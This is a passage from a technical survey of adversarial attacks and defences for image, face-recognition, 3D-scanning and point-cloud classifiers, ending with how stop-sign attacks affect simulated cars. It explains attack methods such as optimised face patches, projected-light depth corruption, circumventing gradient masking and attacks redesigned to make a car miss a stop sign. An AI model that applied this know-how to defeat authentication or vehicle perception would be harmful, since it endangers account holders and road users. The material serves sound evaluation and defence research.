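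Adv-Makeup, from 2021, generates realistic eye shadow and blends it into the attacker's face. It optimises against several face networks at once to improve transfer. GenAP, from the same year, starts with a generator trained on ordinary faces. Instead of adjusting a patch's pixels directly, the attack searches for the latent w that

minimises ‖e(x with the patch from G(w)) − e(x_t)‖,

where x_t is an image of the target. The patch is therefore made of face-like features, which different networks are more likely to interpret in the same way than arbitrary noise.

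Li and colleagues' survey gives best success rates of 22% for Adv-Makeup, 65% for GenAP and 70% for the generated eyeglasses. These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because Adv-Makeup and GenAP are designed to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect, while the 70% comes from attacks made with full access to the network.

Other researchers have put patterns on objects that people have an ordinary reason to wear. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes optimised face masks and a method that chooses the size and position of a medical bandage. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) optimises patches in a 3D simulation of the face under changing angles and light. It reports that these patches passed a commercial liveness check more consistently than earlier ones. Liveness checks look for fake faces, so they may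 not stop an attacker who wears a patch on a real face.

### Attacks on 3D face recognition

A 3D system recognises a face by its shape, which neither a flat photograph nor make-up can imitate. An attacker therefore has to alter the face's shape or the way the sensor measures it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, attacked the measurement. Their laboratory scanner projects stripes onto the face whose brightness rises and falls like a wave. It repeats this N times, moving the stripes slightly each time. From the brightness readings I₀ to I_{N−1} at one camera pixel, it calculates the phase, which is the point's position within a stripe:

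φ = arctan(Σ Iₙ sin(2πn/N) / Σ Iₙ cos(2πn/N)).

The software then works out which stripe it is, which gives the absolute phase φₐ. The column of the projector that lit the point is

u = wφₐ / (2πnₛ),

where w is the width of the projected image in pixels and nₛ is the number of stripes. Triangulation between this column and the camera pixel gives the depth.

Extra light changes the brightness readings, so the software calculates the wrong phase, picks the wrong column and puts the point at the wrong depth. For example, if the projected image has 1,600 columns and 50 stripes, a phase error of 0.2 radians shifts the result by about one column. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and 20 cm between projector and camera, this changes the measured depth of a point on a face 1.5 metres away by about 6 mm. The point cloud then has a bump or dent that is not on the real face.

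The researchers tested two versions. One alters the stripes that the scanner's own projector casts, and moves each point only towards or away from the camera. This requires control of the scanner. The other adds light from a second projector, which is more realistic for an outsider. The brightness at a point is then roughly

I = a n·(s₁ + s₂),

where a is how strongly the skin reflects light, n is the direction the surface faces, and s₁ and s₂ are the light from the two projectors. Both versions optimise the pattern over random head movements and penalise changes to the parts of the face where people would notice them most.

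In simulations where the attacker had full access to five point-cloud classifiers, dodging succeeded 93% to 99% of the time and impersonation 26% to 62%. Impersonation success averaged 47%, only slightly above the 44% for an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the new attack distorted the faces much less. In physical tests on ten people, both versions succeeded 90% of the time at dodging and 40% at impersonation. If 40% means four successes in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

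Li and colleagues measured transfer separately and only for dodging. The success rate averaged 32% across the 20 classifier pairings, compared with 18% for the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack.

These results show that light alone can corrupt depth data, so depth sensing doesn't guarantee that face authentication is safe. They don't show that a phone is vulnerable, because the classifiers chose a name from a fixed list instead of comparing a face with one stored record, and the tests included no liveness check. Phone depth sensors also typically project infrared dots rather than visible stripes, and some phones vary the pattern.

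The closest evidence on commercial systems is *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang et al., 2023). It reports that optimised solid objects with a printed surface exposed weaknesses in three recognition services, four anti-spoofing services, two phones and two access control systems. Depth sensing still helps against simpler attacks. In 2023, the British consumer group Which? reported that a printed photograph had unlocked 19 of the 48 phone models in its recent tests. None of the Apple phones tested, which measure depth, were among the 19.

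### How laboratories test liveness checks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report the detection of presentation attacks. It uses three main error rates:

- the share of attacks of one type that the liveness check takes for genuine;
- the share of genuine attempts that it takes for attacks;
- the share of impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts, including the face comparison.

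The standard separates results by type of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a check misses none of 100 printed photos, 1 of 100 screens and 30 of 100 silicone masks. The average is about 10%, but an attacker with a mask succeeds 30% of the time. Even if none of 150 attacks of one type succeeds, the true success rate for that type could be as high as 2%, and the test provides little evidence about types that the laboratory didn't try.

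The standard describes a method but doesn't set a pass mark, so other organisations choose their own. Google's rules for the strongest class of Android biometrics allow a false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000 for ordinary strangers and up to 7% for spoofs, which is 3,500 times higher.

In 2023, NIST published independent tests of 82 liveness algorithms from 45 developers against nine types of presentation attack. Some algorithms were good at catching two or three types, but none caught them all. The tests covered only software that analyses ordinary images, so the results don't apply to systems that use depth sensors or ask the user to move.

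A liveness check can miss an injection attack even when it works correctly, because an injected recording of the real account holder contains genuine skin, movement and depth cues. Asking the user to turn their head defeats a simple recording, but an attacker can turn their own head while software swaps in the account holder's face in real time. The system therefore also has to check that the images came from a real camera during that session.

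In 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false data into the system. It distinguishes how the false data enters, such as through a virtual camera, from the data itself, such as a deepfake. A tester needs to vary both, because a system that blocks one virtual camera may still accept the same deepfake through another route. ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover these attacks, but ISO and IEC began work on an international standard for them after CEN published its specification.

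### What fraudsters have used

The documented cases from 2024 mostly involve stolen or generated likenesses. That February, the security company Group-IB described malware that tricked people in Asia into recording videos of their faces and photographing their identity documents. Group-IB concluded that criminals used the recordings to make deepfakes and get into bank accounts.

It later reported more than 1,100 attempts to pass an Indonesian lender's identity checks with deepfakes, some fed in through virtual camera software. This figure doesn't show how many attempts led to loans. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, often altered or generated identity documents.

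In one widely cited deepfake fraud that year, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The fraud did not involve face authentication. The deepfakes persuaded a person, so the case is not evidence of how well a face recognition system would have resisted them.

Neither these cases nor the earlier attacks on ID.me with masks, deepfakes and wigs involved an optimised adversarial pattern. There appears to be no confirmed public case of face fraud using such a pattern. Fraudsters have little reason to use one, since a convincing likeness of the victim can work on many systems and requires no knowledge of the model. The record could be incomplete, because a successful impersonation may look like an ordinary login, and an investigator who later notices unusual glasses might not recognise them as the means of attack.

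## Defences and how they are tested

A developer can train a model to resist adversarial examples, or clean each input before the model receives it. Researchers usually judge both kinds of defence by robust accuracy. For n test images and a perturbation budget ε, this is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

An image counts only if the label stays correct under every allowed change. Clean accuracy is the same share with ε = 0.

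Researchers cannot test every allowed change to an image, so they can only set limits on robust accuracy, the share of images a model gets right under all allowed changes. If an attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%. If a proof shows that no allowed change can fool the model on 35 of the 100, robust accuracy is at least 35%. Most published figures come from attacks, so they are upper limits, and they are too high when the attack is weak.

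### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(F(x + δ), y)].

The inner part is the attack on each training image, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images the attack produces.

A linear model with two inputs can illustrate one training step. Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For this example, a positive score is correct and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights are (2, −1), the input is (0.6, 0.5) and the budget is 0.1.

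1. The score is 0.7 and the loss is 0.40.
2. The attack lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1. The score falls to 0.4 and the loss rises to 0.51.
3. The training program computes the gradient for the weights at the altered input (0.5, 0.6) and takes a step of 0.5 against it. The weights become (2.10, −0.88).
4. The loss on the altered input falls to 0.47.

Adversarial training of a neural network needs several attack steps to alter each image before each weight update. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget of 8/255 and took seven PGD steps of 2/255. The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum within the budget. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss still fell steadily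 in their experiments.

The main drawbacks of adversarial training are lower accuracy on clean images and more computation. The same wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Each update takes seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation. The method also needs a large network, as small ones trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label.

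Training against a single attack step takes less compute but is less reliable. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets learned to handle FGSM examples but had no resistance to PGD. Later versions add random noise before the step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one of them, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.7% for N-FGSM and 23.8% for PGD. At 32/255, it was 0% for N-FGSM and 4.1% for PGD.

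### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers that tests them all with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and others reported 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Later that year, *MeanSparse* reported raising the CIFAR-10 record to 75.3% and reaching 62.1% on ImageNet, at the same budgets as the leaderboard. Newer entries may have passed these figures. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces what it calls the top ten CIFAR-10 entries from March 2026, but the best reaches only 66.1%, so its table can't be a complete ranking.

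Even the record model fails on about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and others estimated from the trend that larger models and more data would raise robust accuracy to about 90% at most. They also showed attacked images to people and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some changes within the budget alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Tramèr and colleagues had already demonstrated this problem with handwritten digits. It suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

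A model's high rank also applies only to the norm used in the test. *Auto-ART* found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten models when the attacker could choose among several norms.

### Why many defences only appeared to work

PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it and a method for getting round each.

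Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and so does one at 0.44, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can still use the fact that the rounded image g(x) is close to x. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if rounding did nothing:

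∇ₓL(F(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(F(z), y) at z = g(x).

If this gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack keeps increasing the pixel's value. Once the value passes 0.45, it rounds to 0.5, and the change reaches the network. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

Defences that change the input or the network at random produce stochastic gradients, so a single gradient describes only one random version. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many versions. Researchers also use this method, called expectation over transformation, for printed objects.

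Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop of calculations on the input, for example to find the nearest natural-looking image. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without running the loop.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Under the budgets their designers had chosen, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of it, which kept 15% at a smaller budget.

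They also list signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason:

- a single step does better than many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on its size still fails on some images;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should be possible if the attack is working properly. For example, a black-box attack should never outperform a white-box one, because an attacker with full access can always ignore that access and run the black-box attack. A defence can still mask gradients without showing any of these signs.

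### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack uses everything about the defence, including any filter or detector in front of the model. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and others published a guide to testing defences this way. Its advice includes:

- state the threat model, and assume the attacker knows how the defence works;
- attack the whole defence, not just the classifier inside it;
- run the attack until extra steps and new starting points stop helping;
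- check that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows;
- also try transfer attacks and attacks that don't use gradients;
- count an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

The last rule matters whenever a study reports an average over several attacks. If one attack fools a model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image.

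In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others examined 13 defences that had appeared at major conferences and found all of them much weaker than claimed. Most had been published with an evaluation that their designers called adaptive. Some designers had attacked only part of their defence, or had used a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. The researchers found no single attack method that would have worked on all 13 defences, and recommended designing a simple attack for each one.

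AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, makes a minimum standard easy to apply. It combines two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. One version of PGD uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other uses

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits.

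The second loss guards against a simple form of masking. The stop-sign classifier from the first section gave the logits 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves every label unchanged, but the probability of "stop" becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero and PGD can't start. The second loss is −0.67 both before and after the multiplication, because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by 100.

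Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls AutoAttack "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that does not adapt to new kinds of defence, so RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly, run an optimisation loop on each input or have zero gradients by design.

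Peer reviewers still miss familiar mistakes in how defences are evaluated. In 2024, Carlini traced the apparent strength of Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference that year, to a bug in its evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. Also in 2024, Jie Zhang and others tested a defence that combines predictions from several resolutions and several layers of a network. Its designers had reported 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but standard adaptive attacks reduced it to below 15%.

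Javier Rando and others argued in 2025 that adversarial problems are becoming harder to define, solve and evaluate as research moves to language models. Progress has been slow even on small-perturbation tests, which set a clear limit on the size of the change and a clear criterion for success. With a language model, an attacker may submit any text, and someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Later in 2025, Milad Nasr and others defeated 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, which gives some support to this view. The argument applies to driving systems that read signs, since a sign can carry any wording, but it applies less to classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

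### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. DiffPure, from 2022, first mixes the image x with random noise z,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The idea is that enough noise hides the attacker's pattern, while the main content survives and the model fills in natural detail. It needs no adversarial training, and its designers reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

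This defence is random and runs the input through a long chain of network calls, which are two of the problems described above. Computing the full gradient also takes a lot of memory, so the original tests used approximations. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim attacked the complete process with PGD, averaging the gradient over many random runs. Robust accuracy for the same classifier fell to about 47%, close to the result Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017.

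Andre Kassis and others later found errors in how earlier attacks had calculated the gradient, and reported that purification does even worse against attacks that calculate it correctly. They also point out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the image still fools the classifier 30% of the time after purification, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Classifying several purified copies and taking a majority vote helped, but they designed an attack that defeated this too.

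### Certificates for small changes

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack within the perturbation budget. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, contrast certified methods with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses an attack that finds a high loss within the budget but may miss a higher one, while a certified method calculates an upper bound on the loss.

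Interval propagation is the simplest example of a method for proving that small input changes can't alter a model's label. Suppose the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "speed limit" by 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.3 and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The smallest possible difference is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the label can't change. The bounds are looser in deeper networks because interval arithmetic ignores relationships between neurons. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, these errors can grow until the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

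Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many copies of the image with different random noise and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label and p_B is an upper limit on that of any other, the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

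Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If all we know about the other labels is that p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies 930 of 1,000 noisy copies as "stop". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "stop" is at least about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. A change of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 1.5 brightness steps out of 255. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 size of up to 1.74, more than five times the certified radius. More noise would extend the radius but also make the network wrong more often.

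Jeremy Cohen and others proved the formula in 2019 and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and others raised this to 71% by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Purification is more convincing here than in DiffPure because the proof holds however well the diffusion model works. But an L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each colour value by only a third of one brightness step.

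The certificate does not cover larger changes, which include most rotations, stickers and patches. It guarantees that the answer stays the same under small changes, but that answer may be wrong. It also takes a lot of computation, since running the network on 1,000 copies of each frame from a camera at 30 frames a second would mean 30,000 runs a second.

### Certificates against patches

Early patch defences searched images for suspicious regions and blurred or erased them. In 2020, Ping-yeh Chiang and others broke two of these defences with simple white-box attacks, then used interval propagation to build the first certified patch defence.

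PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and others published in 2022, works with almost any image classifier. It assumes that the attacker controls one patch of limited size, and uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. It classifies the image in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask in turn. If all the masked images get the same label, it returns that label.
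2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If all these images keep the minority label, it returns that label. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

The proof uses the original image, without a patch. If the classifier labels this image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. One mask always covers the patch completely, and adding any second mask gives an image that has already been checked. A wrong minority label therefore fails in round 2, because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the mask that hides the patch gives that label with every second mask.

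On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, or about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. It loses little clean accuracy, but its guarantee depends on the assumed patch size. Eykholt and colleagues put separate stickers on stop signs, and a single mask covering them all would also hide much of the sign.

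The certificate also covers only the label of a whole image. ObjectSeeker, from the same research group, extends masking to detectors and certifies that a patch can't hide an object. It doesn't certify that a patch can't cause false detections.

### Filtering and rebuilding point clouds

Point-cloud defences have developed in a similar way. Unlike the lidar checks for shadows and movement, most of them protect a classifier that receives one object at a time.

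Statistical outlier removal calculates each point's average distance dᵢ to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

dᵢ > μ + ασ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. A common setting is k = 2 and α = 1.1. With μ = 0.10 and σ = 0.02, the limit is 0.122. A point moved far from the surface goes, while one moved by 0.01 probably stays. The filter also deletes ordinary points. If the distances followed a normal curve, about 14% of them would exceed the limit.

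Deleting points has no gradient, so the filter stops attacks that don't account for the filtering. But the classifier still has an ordinary gradient for the points the filter keeps. In 2020, Chengcheng Ma and others used this in the joint gradient based attack (JGBA). JGBA moves points using the combined gradients from the unfiltered and filtered clouds, so that the altered cloud fools the classifier with or without the filter.

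Other defences rebuild the object. DUP-Net filters the point cloud and then uses a network to add points. IF-Defense estimates the underlying surface and moves points back towards it. PointDP applies the idea of DiffPure, adding noise to the cloud and removing it with a diffusion model. PointDP's own evaluation in 2023 included adaptive attacks, which are still uncommon in tests of point-cloud defences.

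In 2020, Jiachen Sun and others designed adaptive attacks against several leading point-cloud defences, including DUP-Net, and the attacks succeeded 100% of the time. They also found that PointNet's max-pooling step, which helps it cope well with randomly missing points, was a weakness in adversarial training. Replacing it with a learned method of combining points raised robust accuracy after this training from 18.5% to 47.0%.

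PointGuard (2021) guarantees that a point cloud's label will not change if an attacker alters a small enough number of points, however far the points move. It classifies many small random samples of the cloud and takes a vote. If the cloud has 1,024 points, each sample contains 16, and the attacker moves 10 points, a sample misses all the moved points with a probability of about (1 − 10/1,024)¹⁶, or 85%. The attacker can therefore affect at most 15% of the votes, so a label that leads by more than 30 percentage points still wins. With 50 altered points, which is within the range that the sparse attack SCP used, more than half the votes could change. The guarantee does not cover rotation, which moves every point.

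### Three recent point-cloud defences

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 report much higher accuracy than Sun and others measured. Each works in a different way.

3D-ANC, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, changes the last layer of the classifier. It gives each class a direction, with equal angles between every two. For 40 classes, the angle is about 91.5 degrees. Training pulls the features of each object towards the direction for its class and away from the most similar other class, so an attacker should have to move them further. ("Adaptive" in the method's full name describes the training, not the attacks.)

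*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network that calculates a correction for every point in a point cloud and adds it before classification. The network learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds, using three kinds of attack. A version trained on only one kind scored 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against the others.

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MRPD, a defence that starts from a point-cloud model linked to a vision-language model. MRPD trains a few extra inputs, called prompts, to bring the model's features closer to those of three other networks. One of these networks takes depth images of the object as input, which many 3D attacks barely affect. The introduction contrasts MRPD with defences that rely on adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation to generate, but MRPD's own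 training data includes point clouds attacked with PGD.

All three studies tested older defences as well. The figures below are average accuracies on ModelNet40.

| Defence | Huang and colleagues, PointNet, 5 attacks | Jung and colleagues, PointNet, 11 attacks | Gu and colleagues, their own base model, 8 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 6.0% | 21.1% |
| Outlier removal | 45.6% | 65.8% | 45.8% |
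| DUP-Net | 45.6% | 72.3% | 45.0% |
| IF-Defense | not tested | 80.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | 25.3% | 76.1% | 65.9% |
| The study's own method | 78.8% | 84.7% | 72.6% |

One study found that adversarial training lowered PointNet's average accuracy under attack, while another found a gain of 70 percentage points. The choice and strength of the attacks affect these averages as much as the defences do. Undefended PointNet kept 64.4% accuracy under Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 0% in Jung and colleagues' tests.

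None of the three papers describes an adaptive attack on its own method. This matters most for APC. Jung and colleagues call their white-box tests the upper bound of attack strength, but the attacks target only the classifier behind APC. With APC in place, PointNet's accuracy was slightly higher under PGD (86.7%) than on clean objects (86.6%), so these attacks can't be close to the worst case. APC is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so an attacker who knew about it could run PGD through both APC and the classifier. Getting past the outlier filter in front of APC would need an approach like JGBA's. Jung and colleagues also say that APC consistently beats other input filters when moved to a new classifier, but it scored 77.2% when moved to PointNet, below IF-Defense's 80.6%.

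3D-ANC raised DGCNN's average accuracy from 27.2% to 80.9%, but a shape-invariant attack reduced accuracy to 28.4%. That attack moves points only along the surface, so attacks with more freedom should be able to do at least as much damage for the same size of change. The other attacks did much less, which suggests they were poorly suited to the new classifier. 3D-ANC also removes outliers before classification, and Huang and colleagues do not describe any attack through this filter.

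MRPD adds no filter, so an ordinary white-box attack already targets the whole defence. The quality of the attacks is less certain. Gu and colleagues used default settings from an earlier benchmark, and PGD only lowered the undefended model's accuracy from 71.0% to 63.8%. Transferred attacks were also more effective than white-box attacks, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of a failed attack. Examples made on a separate PointNet++ model reduced MRPD's average accuracy to 65.7%, while white-box attacks left it at 72.6%. AdvPC, the most effective white-box attack, reduced accuracy to 40.0%, but its transferred version reduced it to 26.4%. An attacker who can choose the method could therefore reduce MRPD's accuracy to 26.4% or less. The transferred clouds may have contained larger changes, which would explain the difference without masked gradients, but in that case the white-box attacks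 made smaller changes than they were allowed to.

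## What reported success rates say about whole systems

Most published success rates count the wrong outputs of a single model. To infer from such a rate that a vehicle is unsafe, four more premises have to hold:

1. The error lasts for enough frames, at a distance where the car has to react.
2. The tracker doesn't correct it.
3. The planner would have acted differently if the output had been right.
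4. No other sensor, map, traffic rule or driver overrides the mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these are 90%, 30%, 50% and 20%, each given that the ones before it hold. The chance of an unsafe action is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.7%. This is far below 90%, but if 1,000 such cars pass an altered sign each day, about 27 will do something unsafe.

### Sixty frames in a row

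Suppose a car's software discards a stop sign it has detected only after missing it in 60 consecutive frames, which takes two seconds at 30 frames a second. If an attack hides the sign in a share p of frames, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 60 misses in a row is p⁶⁰. That chance is about 0.00015% when the attack works in 80% of frames and about 30% when it works in 98%.

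The result depends heavily on how many missed frames it takes for a tracker to drop an object. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists trackers with thresholds of 5 frames (from the driving software Autoware), 6 (from Baidu's Apollo) and 40 (from a research paper).

| Misses needed in a row | 80% per frame | 98% per frame |
|---|---|---|
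| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 6 | 26% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.013% | 45% |
| 60 | 0.00015% | 30% |

Each figure is the chance for one particular run of frames, but an approaching car records many overlapping runs. At a success rate of 80%, the chance of at least six misses in a row within 60 frames is over 99%. The Apollo setting then requires four detections in a row before it tracks the sign again, and the chance of detecting the sign in all of any given four frames is 0.16%. The same attack would therefore usually defeat a six-frame rule but almost never a 60-frame rule.

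In real footage, an attack's results in consecutive frames are correlated, because the frames show the sign from nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light. This can help the attacker. If an altered sign fools the detector in every frame of 80% of approaches and in no frame of the rest, the success rate per frame is 80%, and so is the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 60 frames of an approach. But success also changes with distance, which can hurt the attacker. If the attack hides the sign in the first 48 frames of every approach and fails in the last 12, the rate per frame is again 80%, but the chance that the detector misses the sign in all 60 frames is zero.

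An attacker can also target the tracker directly. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) did this, and its title describes the attack as the first on multiple object tracking. In principle, slightly moving an object's box in a few frames can make the tracker calculate a false speed, so the attacker doesn't have to hide the object for long.

### Detection quality and safe driving

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the third premise, that planning depends on the error. They attacked two detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a pair of cameras, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, and passed the boxes to a planner in 600 recorded driving scenes. The safe driving rate is

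(share of scenes where the planner finds a path) × (1 − share of those paths that end in a collision).

The table shows results for a car staying in its lane. Precision is the average precision for the easiest class of objects.

| Detector and attack | Precision, before and after | Safe driving, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, one small step on every pixel | 70.9%, 22.0% | 95.8%, 96.0% |
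| DSGN, patch in the lane ahead | 70.9%, 65.0% | 95.8%, 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch in the lane ahead | 56.5%, 47.8% | 95.3%, 54.7% |

The attack that lowered precision the most had no clear effect on driving, while a patch that lowered it by less than nine percentage points nearly halved the safe driving rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the false objects appeared. Changes to the whole image mostly created false objects at the roadside, outside the car's path, where the texture is more complex than on the road. These false objects disappeared when the researchers replaced the roadside texture with road surface in example scenes. The patch created only a few false objects, but some of them blocked the lane.

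Most of the fall to 54.7% came from scenes in which the planner found no path. With the patch, it found one in 57.5% of scenes, compared with 96.4% without it, while the collision rate among planned paths rose from 1.1% to 4.7%. A car that finds no path may stop, which can be dangerous in traffic but is different from a collision.

Small changes to every pixel also sometimes increased collisions. At the strongest setting, they raised Stereo R-CNN's collision rate from 3.3% to 11.3% when the car moved into the lane on its right.

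The precision measure may also exaggerate the gap. It counts a box as wrong if its overlap with the true box is 70% or less, but a planner can avoid a car whose box is slightly misplaced. The planner's goal was only 15 metres ahead, and the researchers didn't run it without any detections to see how many scenes needed a detector. They edited the images digitally with full access to the models, and their framework had no tracker.

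### Stop signs in a simulated car

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues included a tracker, a planner and a controller. The researchers printed stop signs altered by three published attacks, Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and the later SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found them. They then ran a simulated car that missed the sign at the measured rates.

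The attacks hid the sign in up to 71.2% of frames on average, but none made the car cross the stop line at 40, 48 or 56 km/h (25, 30 or 35 mph) in the cases where it stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. They worked best at long range, where the car still had time to detect the sign as it got closer. For example, the car needs about 15 metres to brake from 48 km/h, and the detector YOLO v3 found the sign altered by the SIB attack in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

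The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is RP2's average success rate against YOLO v2 over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would score 66.4%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's behaviour. A sign's height in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a distant sign grows slowly as the car approaches. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attacks weighted sizes by 1/s² instead of equally, as earlier attacks had, and covered only distances between the car's braking distance and the furthest point at which the detector finds the sign.

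| Attack and detector | Speed | Original violations | Redesigned violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 40 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 40 km/h | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 48 km/h | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 40 km/h | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 48 km/h | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 56 km/h | 0% | 100% |

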